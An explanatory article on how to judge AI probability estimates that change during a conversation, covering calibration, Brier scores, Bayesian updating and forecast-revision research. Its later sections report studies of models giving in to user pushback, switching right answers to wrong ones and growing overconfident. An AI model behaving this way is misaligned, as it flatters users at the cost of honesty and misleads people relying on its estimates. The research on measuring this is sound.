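# How to trust AI probability estimates that change during a conversation

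## What a changing AI estimate is and what it means to trust it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude will estimate the probability of almost any claim if a user asks. When the user asks again a few messages later, the estimate has often changed.

Suppose the owner of a small bicycle workshop is waiting for 500 wheel hubs, due on Friday. The owner asks an AI assistant how likely the supplier is to deliver on time, and it answers 40%. The owner pastes in an email in which the supplier promises to ship on Wednesday, and the assistant raises its estimate to 70%. The owner writes, "That sounds high to me," and it drops to 45%. The owner asks the assistant to think again, and it answers 65%. In a separate conversation, a colleague asks the same assistant the same question and gets 40%, then 50%, 60% and 65%.

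An estimate is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the AI gives for a stated claim. A stream is the sequence of estimates for one claim, and a revision is the difference between one estimate and the next. A flip-flop is a revision in one direction followed by a revision back.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Revisions (percentage points) |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Stream A | 40% | 70% | 45% | 65% | +30, −25, +20 |
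| Stream B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 65% | +10, +10, +5 |

The two streams have the same starting and ending estimates. Stream B looks steadier, but the numbers alone don't show that it is more reliable. The supplier's email may fully justify the jump to 70%, and the colleague's assistant may have gradually raised its estimate without any evidence.

### A fixed claim or the model's current answer

The four estimates can be compared because they all concern the same claim, that the hubs will arrive by Friday. Much of the research on AI confidence instead measures a model's confidence in whichever answer it currently rates most likely.

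Suppose the owner had asked which day the hubs would come. The assistant says Thursday and is 60% sure; later it says the following Monday and is 55% sure. These figures don't form a stream because they belong to different claims, and the 5-point difference between them doesn't measure the change in the chance of delivery by Friday, which is what the owner cares about. That chance was at least 60% according to the first reply and at most 45% according to the second, so it fell by at least 15 points.

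Researchers run into the same difficulty in experiments. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models (the text-generating systems behind AI assistants) clues to a secret city, one at a time (it is in Asia, inland, tropical, in the southeast of the continent). After each clue the model named its best guess, and the researchers measured its confidence. If a model's guess changes from Chiang Mai to Bogor between two clues, the two confidence figures are about different cities. So the researchers also measured confidence in the true answer throughout, and that figure rose much more consistently as the model received more clues. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) challenged a model repeatedly and stopped when it gave up its first answer, because any later figure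 would have concerned a different belief.

What a confidence estimate means also depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) separates the confidence a model states before it starts reasoning from the confidence it states after answering. The first is the chance that the model will get the question right, and the second is the chance that this particular answer is right, so the two can differ without anything having gone wrong.

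### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

An assistant is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. For example, if it gives each of a hundred deliveries a 70% chance of arriving on time and 71 do, its estimates were well calibrated, but if only 40 do, it was overconfident. One delivery is very little evidence of calibration, since a 70% estimate allows for either outcome.

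Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils this down to one figure. Sort the answers into groups of similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Say an assistant answers 100 questions. It is 90% sure of each of 60 answers and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%, a gap of 15 points. It is 60% sure of each of the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55%, a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, or 0.11.

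ECE has known weaknesses. It depends on how one divides the forecasts into groups, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. It can also be low for a forecaster who knows nothing about the case at hand. If 60% of deliveries in the trade arrive on time, an assistant that says 60% every time will have an ECE of about zero but won't help anyone tell which orders will be late.

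The Brier score is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 if the claim proves true, 0 if not), averaged over cases without grouping them. Lower scores are better. An estimate of 65% scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225 if the hubs arrive on time and 0.65² = 0.4225 if they are late. Always estimating 50% gives a score of 0.25, whatever the outcomes.

The Brier score also rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If someone believes the probability is q but states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The second term reflects the uncertainty of the event, and it makes raw scores hard to compare across sets of questions. If 95% of deliveries arrive on time, a forecaster who always says 95% scores 0.0475 without looking at any orders. For this reason, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models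 on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compares their Brier scores with that of a base-rate forecast.

Averaged over all four estimates, stream A scores 0.219 and stream B 0.223 if the hubs arrive on time. If they arrive late, A scores 0.319 and B 0.298. Which stream scores better depends on the outcome, and the margins are small, so we can't tell from one delivery which conversation was better and would need many streams with known outcomes.

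*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides a full-size example of all three measures. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. The model stated a probability for each problem and then tried to solve them. After the researchers removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly posed, 87 remained.

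| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Actually solved |
|--|--|--|--|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solved problems, but it solved only 9 (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by estimating 50% for every problem. However, when one solved and one unsolved problem were picked at random, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The estimates could therefore have helped someone choose which problem to try first, but not predict how many the model would solve.

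Open research problems that a model picks for itself are an extreme test, so we shouldn't expect a 51-point gap on deliveries. On easier questions, the gaps shrink but don't always disappear. In the question-answering audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong (2026)*, GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. Accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration either. Of the 15 models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested on 200 multiple-choice questions, five had worse Brier scores than someone would get by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence.

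### How to get a number out of a language model

The workshop owner simply asked the assistant for a number. Researchers call the result verbalized confidence. This method works with any assistant, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) argues that the stated figure reflects how firmly a model has settled on an answer more than whether the answer is right.

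Another approach is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so the answers vary, and 13 matching answers out of 20 give a confidence of 65%. This works reasonably well for questions of fact but can mislead for forecasts. A model that puts the chance of on-time delivery at 65% may sensibly answer "yes" all 20 times, which gives 100% agreement. For forecasts, a better method is to ask for the probability itself several times and average the replies, a variant that *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) describes.

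The remaining approach estimates confidence from the probabilities a language model uses to generate text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a researcher with access can read those probabilities directly. In one common version, the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of "true" as the model's confidence.

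Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer, so reading them is not necessarily more objective than asking the model. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the preceding text. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and question set, the change reversed whether asking the model or reading token probabilities gave the lower expected calibration error (ECE).

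Another problem is that models that reason at length before answering spread their uncertainty over the whole chain of reasoning, so one token at the end captures little of it. Users also often can't get token probabilities or see a model's internals. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that the provider returned only an error when asked for token probabilities from Astra, the large language model used for the harder cases. Of the 27 methods compared in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), 16 need access to the model's internals. Someone using a commercial assistant usually has to rely on the number it states, perhaps after asking for it more than once.

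### What can move an estimate

The most obvious cause of a revision is new evidence, such as a supplier's email containing something the assistant didn't know. Further reasoning can also move an estimate, as when the model works out that a Wednesday shipment leaves two days for a journey that takes three. Estimates also vary randomly, so the same question, with nothing added, may get 60% in one run and 70% in the next. Another cause is pushback, which is a user's disagreement or doubt that brings no new evidence, like the owner's remark that 70% sounded high. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, persuasive messages of this sort made calibration worse. The model also reads its own earlier text, which can affect its later estimates. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that models were more confident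 in an answer presented as their own than in the identical answer presented as the user's.

One message can trigger several of these at once. If the owner had written "that sounds high, they were late twice this spring", the message would have contained evidence as well as doubt, and some drop from 70% would have been justified. But it would be hard to tell how much of a 25-point drop was due to the two late deliveries.

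### Trust and warranted reliance

Researchers distinguish a reader's trust in an estimate from their reliance on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, such as whether a person takes the advice. The owner may rely on the assistant's number without trusting the assistant, because there is nothing else to base a decision on.

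Under one definition, reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Similarly, *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) gives the usual condition that trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If the colleague trusts stream B because its numbers climbed smoothly, that trust is unwarranted unless smooth streams tend to be more accurate. This is true even if 65% happens to be an excellent estimate.

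The definition of appropriate reliance is hard to apply to probabilities, because a 65% estimate for one delivery is neither correct nor incorrect advice. The natural substitute is to rely on an estimate to the extent that estimates of the same kind, made at the same point in a conversation, have performed well. The point in the conversation matters because an assistant may be well calibrated in its first reply but poorly calibrated in its fourth, after three rounds of objections. A score taken only from first replies would miss this, so Zhang, Li and colleagues compute expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each turn.

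Benk and Sokol doubt that this kind of standard works everywhere, because it assumes a stable reference point, which an assistant can shift by changing what its user believes or wants. After a discouraging estimate of 40%, the owner might decide that Friday never mattered and that the real question is whether to keep this supplier at all. A record of on-time forecasts wouldn't show whether that change was for the better. The objection is strong for open-ended decisions but much weaker for a claim with a date on it, since anyone can check on Friday whether the hubs have come.

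### The comparison with weather forecasts

Weather services have long revised probabilities in public and have studied the results closely. Global weather models usually produce new forecasts every 6 to 12 hours (Richardson, Cloke and colleagues, 2024, *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*), so a given Friday can have dozens of forecasts before it arrives. Weather archives therefore hold many complete series of forecasts along with the actual outcomes, which research on AI conversations mostly lacks.

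Weather forecasters have the workshop owner's problem too. When successive forecasts of the same event differ by a lot, they call this jumpiness. *Jumpiness*, from the user guide of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives forecasts of 17, 13, 16, 12 and 18°C for the same place and time as an example of flip-flopping, and 18, 16, 16, 15 and 14°C as an example of a trend. Stream A flip-flops and stream B follows a trend. The guide says that customers dislike jumpy forecasts, but it warns against treating a forecast as more reliable because it has barely changed since the previous run.

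The comparison is weak in one important respect, because a new weather forecast takes in fresh observations, whereas an AI may lower its estimate when the user only says that it sounds high. The workshop owner said something very similar and got a revision of 25 points. Methods for measuring changes between forecasts can still be applied fairly directly to AI conversations, but weather research gives little help with revisions that the user provoked.

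## How much a sound probability should move

A sound probability moves when new evidence comes in, and the person who holds it can't predict whether it will go up or down on average. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence.

Suppose the workshop owner puts the chance of on-time delivery at 40% and can check whether the supplier has booked a courier for Wednesday. By this stage, the supplier has usually booked a courier for 80% of the orders that arrive on time and for 30% of those that arrive late. Out of 100 orders, that gives:

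| | On time | Late | Total | Chance of arriving on time |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Courier booked | 32 | 18 | 50 | 64% |
| No booking | 8 | 42 | 50 | 16% |
| All orders | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |

A booking raises the probability to 64%, and the lack of one lowers it to 16%. Bayes' rule does the same sum with probabilities:

P(on time | booking) = (0.4 × 0.8) ÷ (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.32 ÷ 0.50 = 64%

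The two results of the check are equally likely, and the average of 64% and 16% is 40%, which is where the owner started. The same thing happens with any test, as long as we weight each new probability by the chance of the result that leads to it:

P(booking) × P(on time | booking) + P(no booking) × P(on time | no booking) = P(on time)

The left side splits the on-time deliveries into those with a booking and those without, so it must add up to all of them. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value, given everything known now, equals its present value. Researchers now also test language models for this property.

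The expectation here is based on what the forecaster knows. A supplier who knows that the hubs haven't left the factory can predict that the owner's estimate will fall. The martingale property only rules out revisions that the owner could have predicted from what they already knew.

It also applies to the last step, when the owner learns the outcome and the probability becomes 100% or 0%. For the average to stay at 40%, the hubs must arrive on time in 40% of such cases, which is what calibration means. But a forecaster can be calibrated at every step and still update badly. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a forecaster who remembers only the latest piece of evidence. Suppose the claim starts at 50% and each piece of evidence points the right way 75% of the time. The forecaster will always say 75% or 25%, which is correct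 given only the latest piece. These estimates are calibrated, but they keep swinging between the two values and never get closer to the truth. The changes are also predictable, because after an estimate of 75% the next one averages about 56%.

### Why revisions should be uncorrelated

Forecasters who can predict how their estimate will change should make that change now. For example, if an assistant says 40% but its estimates usually climb to about 50% over the next few messages, whatever those messages contain, 50% is the better estimate from the start.

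*Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned this idea into a test for fixed-event forecasts, which are successive forecasts of one event, such as inflation in a particular year. If forecasters make full use of their own past forecasts, each revision should be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, so a rise shouldn't make either another rise or a fall more likely.

Bakhshi, Kapetanios and Yates (2003), in *Rational expectations and fixed-event forecasts*, show that a sound forecaster's past revisions don't help to predict later ones. The error in any forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, which equals the sum of all the revisions still to come, counting the final jump to the outcome as a revision. If the forecaster is sound, past revisions can't predict that error. Just before the outcome, only one revision remains, so its expected value must be zero whatever the earlier revisions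 were. One step earlier, two revisions remain and their expected sum is zero. Since the last one has an expected value of zero, so does the other. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the first forecast.

### Movement and uncertainty

The size of revisions matters as well as their direction. Augenblick and Rabin measure the uncertainty of an estimate p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They measure movement as the sum of the squared revisions. Their main result is that expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty for a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule, so someone whose estimates move a lot should, on average, become much more certain.

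The courier example confirms this. The estimate moves 24 points either way, so movement is 0.24² = 0.0576. Uncertainty starts at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It falls to 0.2304 if there is a booking and 0.1344 if there isn't, which averages 0.1824. The expected reduction is therefore 0.24 − 0.1824 = 0.0576.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If an estimate goes from p to q, then

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

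For a martingale, q equals p on average, so the right side averages zero. If movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty over many revisions, the estimates have tended to drift back towards 50%, and if it falls short, they have tended to drift away.

Augenblick and Rabin use a simple model to show how common errors upset this balance. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds (40% is odds of 2 to 3) by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence turns up when the claim is true than when it is false. A booking has a likelihood ratio of 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.7. In the model, a biased forecaster gives one of these two factors too much weight or too little. Squaring a factor counts it twice, and taking its square root counts it at half strength. Here is what each error does to the courier example:

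| How the forecaster updates | After a booking | After no booking | Average | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Correctly | 64% | 16% | 40% | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Counts the evidence twice (over-reaction) | 83% | 5% | 44% | 0.151 | 0.144 |
| Half-counts the evidence (under-reaction) | 52% | 26% | 39% | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Half-counts the prior (base-rate neglect) | 69% | 19% | 44% | 0.063 | 0.055 |
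| Counts the prior twice (confirmation bias) | 54% | 11% | 33% | 0.051 | 0.066 |

Over-reaction and base-rate neglect produce too much movement, while under-reaction and confirmation bias produce too little. Some of the gaps between the two measures are tiny, such as the gap of less than 0.002 for the under-reacting forecaster, even though that forecaster gives the evidence only half its weight.

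### What one stream can show

The two streams from the workshop both start at 40% and end at 65%, so uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.2275 in each, a reduction of 0.0125. Movement in stream A (40%, 70%, 45%, 65%) is 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.1925, about 15 times the reduction. Movement in stream B (40%, 50%, 60%, 65%) is 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.0225, just under twice the reduction.

The two quantities are equal only on average, so a ratio of fifteen is not necessarily a sign of faulty updating. In the courier example, finding a booking moves the estimate by 0.0576 and reduces uncertainty by only 0.0096, a ratio of six, even though the updating is correct. Finding no booking makes up the difference by reducing uncertainty by 0.1056.

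A single stream can still contain so much movement that sound updating becomes implausible. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so a sound forecaster's expected movement over a whole stream, including the final jump, equals the uncertainty at the start, which is 0.24 for an estimate that begins at 40%. Because movement can't be negative, a sound forecaster's total will exceed 20 times that figure, or 4.8, at most 5% of the time. If the hubs come late, stream A's total is 0.615. By the same reasoning, the chance of a sound forecaster producing at least that much movement is at most 39%, which is far too high to rule out sound updating.

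Those limits are cautious. For streams that start at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin lower the 5% limit from 5 to 2.69 with a more careful argument, and their numerical work suggests that the true figure is about 1.31. Stream A is also well below 1.31.

There is no equivalent limit for too little movement. Suppose the owner has heard nothing from the supplier, who always emails if an order will be late. Each day without an email is mildly good news, and an email would send the estimate to zero. To keep the average at 40%, a sound estimate would have an 80% chance of rising to 50% and a 20% chance of dropping to zero. If later steps work the same way, the estimate follows stream B exactly in 62% of cases and drops to zero in the other 38%. Someone who saw only the climb could not tell how likely a drop to zero had been.

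With many streams, an analyst can average the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction over all the revisions and check whether it is close to zero. The streams should concern unrelated claims, because one port strike could delay a hundred deliveries at once. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 16 streams like A or 134 like B. Even then, the test can miss mild faults. They simulated forecasters who over-reacted slightly by raising each likelihood ratio to the power of 1.2. The test detected the fault in 10% of samples of 10 streams, 23% of samples of 30 and 62% of samples of 100. Each of those streams contained 100 pieces of evidence, far more than most conversations contain.

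Random variation in the estimates also adds movement. If each estimate contains independent noise with a standard deviation of s, every revision adds 2s² to the expected excess movement. Noise of about 4 percentage points would account for all of stream B's excess movement, and about 17 points would account for stream A's. Augenblick and Rabin suggest treating noise that large as a fault, rather than correcting for it, when it reflects real changes in what someone believes.

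### Why a smooth trend can be a fault

If an assistant's streams usually climbed like stream B, its revisions would be as predictable as regular flip-flops. After the first 10-point rise, the owner could expect another, so the assistant should have raised its estimate by more the first time.

This probably happens because the assistant takes in evidence too slowly. If the supplier's email alone justified 65%, a sound estimate would have jumped from 40% to 65% and stayed there until something else happened. In stream B the owner gets 50% and then 60%, both too low, and might pay for a backup order in the meantime. Bakhshi and colleagues show the difference in a chart where rational forecasts approach the outcome along a spiky path and inefficient ones along a smooth curve.

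Movement is a poor way to detect this fault. Going from 40% to 65% in one jump gives a movement of 0.0625. Splitting the jump into three steps cuts that to 0.0225, which is still above the 0.0125 reduction in uncertainty, so a stream that moved too slowly appears to have moved too much. The correlation between successive revisions is a more direct check. It is positive when forecasters spread their response to evidence over several revisions, and negative when they overshoot and then correct themselves. Augenblick and Rabin found that their test was better than correlation tests at detecting the four errors in the table above. But they expect correlation tests to be better at catching an over-reaction that the forecaster soon reverses, so it makes sense to use both.

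### When confidence should rise

The martingale property applies only to a fixed claim. Confidence in the current best answer should rise on average as evidence comes in.

Before checking for a booking, the owner's best answer is "late", at 60%. If there is a booking, the best answer becomes "on time", at 64%. If there isn't, it remains "late", now at 84%. Confidence in the best answer therefore averages 74% after the check, a rise of 14 points, even though the probability of on-time delivery still averages 40%. If the owner stuck with "late" whatever the check showed, confidence in that answer would average 60%. Being able to switch to a more likely answer can raise this average but never lower it.

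The probability of the true answer should also rise on average. If the hubs will arrive on time, there is an 80% chance of finding a booking, so the probability of "on time" goes from 40% to an average of 0.8 × 64% + 0.2 × 16% = 54.4%. If they will be late, the probability of "late" goes from 60% to an average of 69.6%. Averaged over both cases, the probability of the true answer rises from 52% to 63.5%. This doesn't conflict with the martingale property, because the owner doesn't know in advance which answer is true and so can't use the expected rise to adjust the estimate.

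For a yes-or-no claim, this rise is always exactly twice the reduction in uncertainty. Here it is 0.1152, or 2 × 0.0576.

The models in the secret-city experiment were right to become more confident in the true city, but that doesn't mean their confidence rose by the right amount. Forecasters' stated uncertainty should likewise shrink as an event approaches, and Tracy, Clements and Rich (2024) found strong evidence that this happens among professional forecasters.

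### How human forecasters do on these tests

Economists have tested published forecasts for predictable revisions since the 1980s. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) examined about 1,200 forecast adjustments from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters took in new information slowly, which suggested they disliked large, rapid changes. Nordhaus later ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of them, successive revisions were positively correlated, which economists call smoothing.

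Later results have been more mixed. *Analyzing Fixed-Event Forecast Revisions* (Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2013) lists studies that estimate how far each revision predicts the next. One study of forecasts for 18 industrialised countries found a coefficient of 0.33, meaning that after raising a forecast by 1 point, forecasters raised it by another third of a point on average at the next revision. But *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (Clements, 1997) found average coefficients of −0.41 for GDP and −0.23 for inflation in forecasts from a British research institute. Economists usually interpret negative coefficients as over-reaction, where forecasters revise too far and then partly reverse the change.

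Bakhshi and colleagues studied monthly forecasts of British inflation from about 70 fund managers. They found inconclusive evidence that the managers revised their forecasts inefficiently, and they warned that the data covered only seven inflation figures.

Chang and colleagues argue that the sign of the correlation between successive revisions isn't enough to show whether forecasters are smoothing or over-reacting. They treat a published forecast as the sum of a statistical model's output and an expert's intuition. An expert who ignores the model and makes up a number each month, unrelated to the last, would produce a correlation of −0.5 without reacting to any news, because a high number probably follows an upward revision and precedes a downward one. Under other assumptions about the expert's intuition, forecasters who play down the news can also produce a negative correlation. A correlation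 of zero doesn't prove that the forecasts are sound either, because an expert whose made-up number drifts by random steps would also produce zero.

The objection is a good one, but it concerns why revisions are correlated. If they are correlated across many events, someone could still have predicted them and improved the forecasts. To find out what went wrong, researchers need to know what news the forecasters had and when.

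Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who gave probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Random noise could produce that much excess only if it had a standard deviation of about 13 points at an estimate of 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. Among the more active forecasters, those whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much during sports matches, or 1% after the researchers removed very small trades.

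The strength of the evidence may help explain why people smooth in some settings and over-react in others. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster could therefore over-react to rumours and still respond too slowly to a decisive report.

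A published forecast may also differ from what the forecaster believes. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turen (2024) studied professional forecasts of annual US inflation from 2010 to 2019. Forecasters could revise at any time but did so only about five times a year, and the average revision was a quarter of a percentage point. Baley and Turen argue that revising has drawbacks, such as the effort or the risk of looking unsteady, and that forecasters don't like to stray far from the consensus. Forecasters therefore wait, then make one large revision that reflects several months of news. This looks like an over-reaction to the latest news, and Baley and Turen think it explains part of the apparent over-reaction in such surveys. Forecasters may also change their minds during a long run of identical forecasts.

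Some revisions make forecasts worse. In *Going with your Gut*, Singleton, Reade and Brown (2019) studied 150 people who each predicted the score of all 380 English Premier League matches in the 2017/18 season. The players changed 3,582 of their predictions, or about 6%. Their final picks for those matches were right 7.7% of the time, whereas their first picks would have been right 9.2% of the time. This was partly because players changed the number of goals by too much. When they changed the predicted result (win, draw or loss), their final picks were no worse than their first ones.

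These were single guesses, so the martingale tests don't apply to them directly, but they do show people revising with little or no new evidence. Players typically made their first and last predictions about a minute apart. Some may have looked up betting odds or team news in that time, but most probably knew little more about the match than when they started.

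## Why AI estimates change when no evidence has arrived

A sound estimate changes only in response to new information, so two of the revisions in the workshop owner's conversation need another explanation. The assistant lowered its estimate from 70% to 45% after the owner wrote "That sounds high to me", and raised it to 65% when the owner asked it to think again. Neither message contained any facts about the hubs.

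An AI's probability estimate can change without new evidence because of random variation, pushback from the user, or the model's own earlier replies. These causes usually act together, so researchers separate them by changing one thing at a time. They measure random variation by asking the same question in several new conversations. To measure the effect of pushback, they delete the user's objection and keep everything else the same. To measure the effect of the model's earlier replies, they hide its first answer.

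Most of these experiments count changed answers, not changed probabilities. For a yes-or-no claim, the answer changes when the estimate crosses 50%. Counting changed answers therefore misses a drop from 90% to 60% but includes one from 51% to 49%.

### Random variation between answers

The size of the random variation depends on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a language model make a forecast for each of 6,075 survey responses, three times from identical input. About 96% of the variance in the forecasts came from differences between survey responses, and about 4% came from differences between repeated forecasts for the same response.

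Whether that is negligible depends on how varied the cases are. Suppose an assistant's delivery estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across all the owner's orders. If 4% of the variance were noise, the noise would have a standard deviation of 4 points. Two answers to the same question would differ by 10 points or more about 8% of the time, and by 25 points almost never. Noise of that size could explain all of stream B's excess movement, but not stream A's.

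Yes-or-no conclusions can vary much more, because a small shift near the dividing line reverses them. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents analysed the same financial data several times. Two runs of the same frontier model disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. The smaller Qwen3-32B reached the same conclusion in all three runs on only 45% of the samples with no real effect and 15% of those with a weak one.

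Estimates can also shift from one week to the next. In an experiment described in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked chatbots the same questions day after day in September 2026. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave much more neutral ratings. It normally rated at most 2.5% of actions as having no material effect, but that share rose to 8% at one setting and 14% at another. Its stated confidence also fell. The ratings returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic had published no change to Opus 5's instructions, and the researchers don't know what caused the shift. Someone who measured random variation by asking a question 20 times in one afternoon would have missed it.

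### Pushback

To measure the effect of an objection, researchers need to know how often the model would have changed its answer anyway. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed short conversations consisting of a question, the model's answer, one line from the user and a request to answer again. In the control version, they deleted only the user's line. The line's effect is the difference between how often the model changed its answer with the line and without it. Some models often change their answers without any objection. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time in part of an arithmetic test.

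Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 of these replays on 11 frontier models. Here is how much two kinds of objection raised the rate of changed answers for four of them, on 240 short moral dilemmas:

| Model | User gives the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User tentatively disputes the answer |
|--|--|--|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
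| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

The models' rankings under the two objections were almost unrelated, so a single score for "giving in to users" can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its estimates in this part of the study.

Pushback changed answers most often when the model was already undecided. Huang and Zhang first asked each model each question 21 times. The opposite opinion changed answers about 40 percentage points more often when at least 4 of those 21 answers had gone the other way than when all 21 had agreed. An estimate near 50% is therefore probably much easier to change than one near 95%. But pushback also changed some unanimous answers, and because unanimous answers were so common, they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

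An objection can also suggest a replacement answer, which makes a big difference on open questions. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) separated the act of disagreeing from the answer that the user supplies. Qwen2.5-7B still had 81 answers wrong after being asked once to answer again. Further requests corrected only two of them, but a message containing the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. The model also readily adopted plausible wrong answers, often dropping right answers for them. When users only said that an answer was wrong, the model's answers became less stable but no closer to the truth.

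Tran's questions had many possible answers, whereas Huang and Zhang's had only two, so disagreeing with one answer implied the other. The workshop owner's "That sounds high to me" is somewhere in between, because the assistant can infer from it which way to move its estimate but not how far.

### Calibration after pushback

A model that changes its answer under pressure could still be calibrated if its confidence fell along with its accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this with 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science) and NQ (general knowledge). Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model Meta released in 2024, answered each question in a few words.

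The researchers then sent the model a message chosen at random from eight kinds: an expression of doubt, an emotional appeal, a claim that most people would disagree, an instruction to reconsider, an insult, mild disagreement, an accusation that the model had misread the question, or a suggestion of a particular other answer. None of the messages gave a reason. The researchers measured confidence by averaging the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

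To track calibration through a conversation, the researchers defined expected calibration error (ECE) at turn T, which is calculated only from the answers given at that turn. The last column of the table shows this error after applying MTCal, their proposed remedy.

| Question set | ECE at turn 1 | ECE at turn 2 | ECE at turn 2 with MTCal |
|--|--|--|--|
| TriviaQA | 6.43 points | 26.41 points | 2.31 points |
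| SciQ | 7.32 points | 21.56 points | 6.39 points |
| NQ | 24.12 points | 34.97 points | 6.07 points |

One message raised the error by 19.98 points on TriviaQA and 14.24 on SciQ. For NQ the paper reports a rise of 10.30 points, although its own table implies 10.85. In each case the model became more overconfident. It switched from right answers to wrong ones far more often than from wrong to right, and its confidence didn't fall as much as its accuracy.

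On average, 23.7% of the conversations in which a model's confidence rose had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. This figure leaves out every conversation in which confidence fell or stayed the same, so it isn't the chance that pushback will turn a right answer into a wrong one. When the answer changes, the confidence figures before and after are for different answers. If a model is 60% sure of the right answer and then 80% sure of a wrong one, its confidence has risen by 20 points, but its probability for the right answer has fallen from 60% to at most 20%.

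When Llama was asked to state its confidence, its error on TriviaQA still rose from 22 to 42 points. Across six ways of estimating or correcting confidence, the error rose by an average of 10.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.6 for Qwen2.5 7B and 2.9 for Gemma 2 9B.

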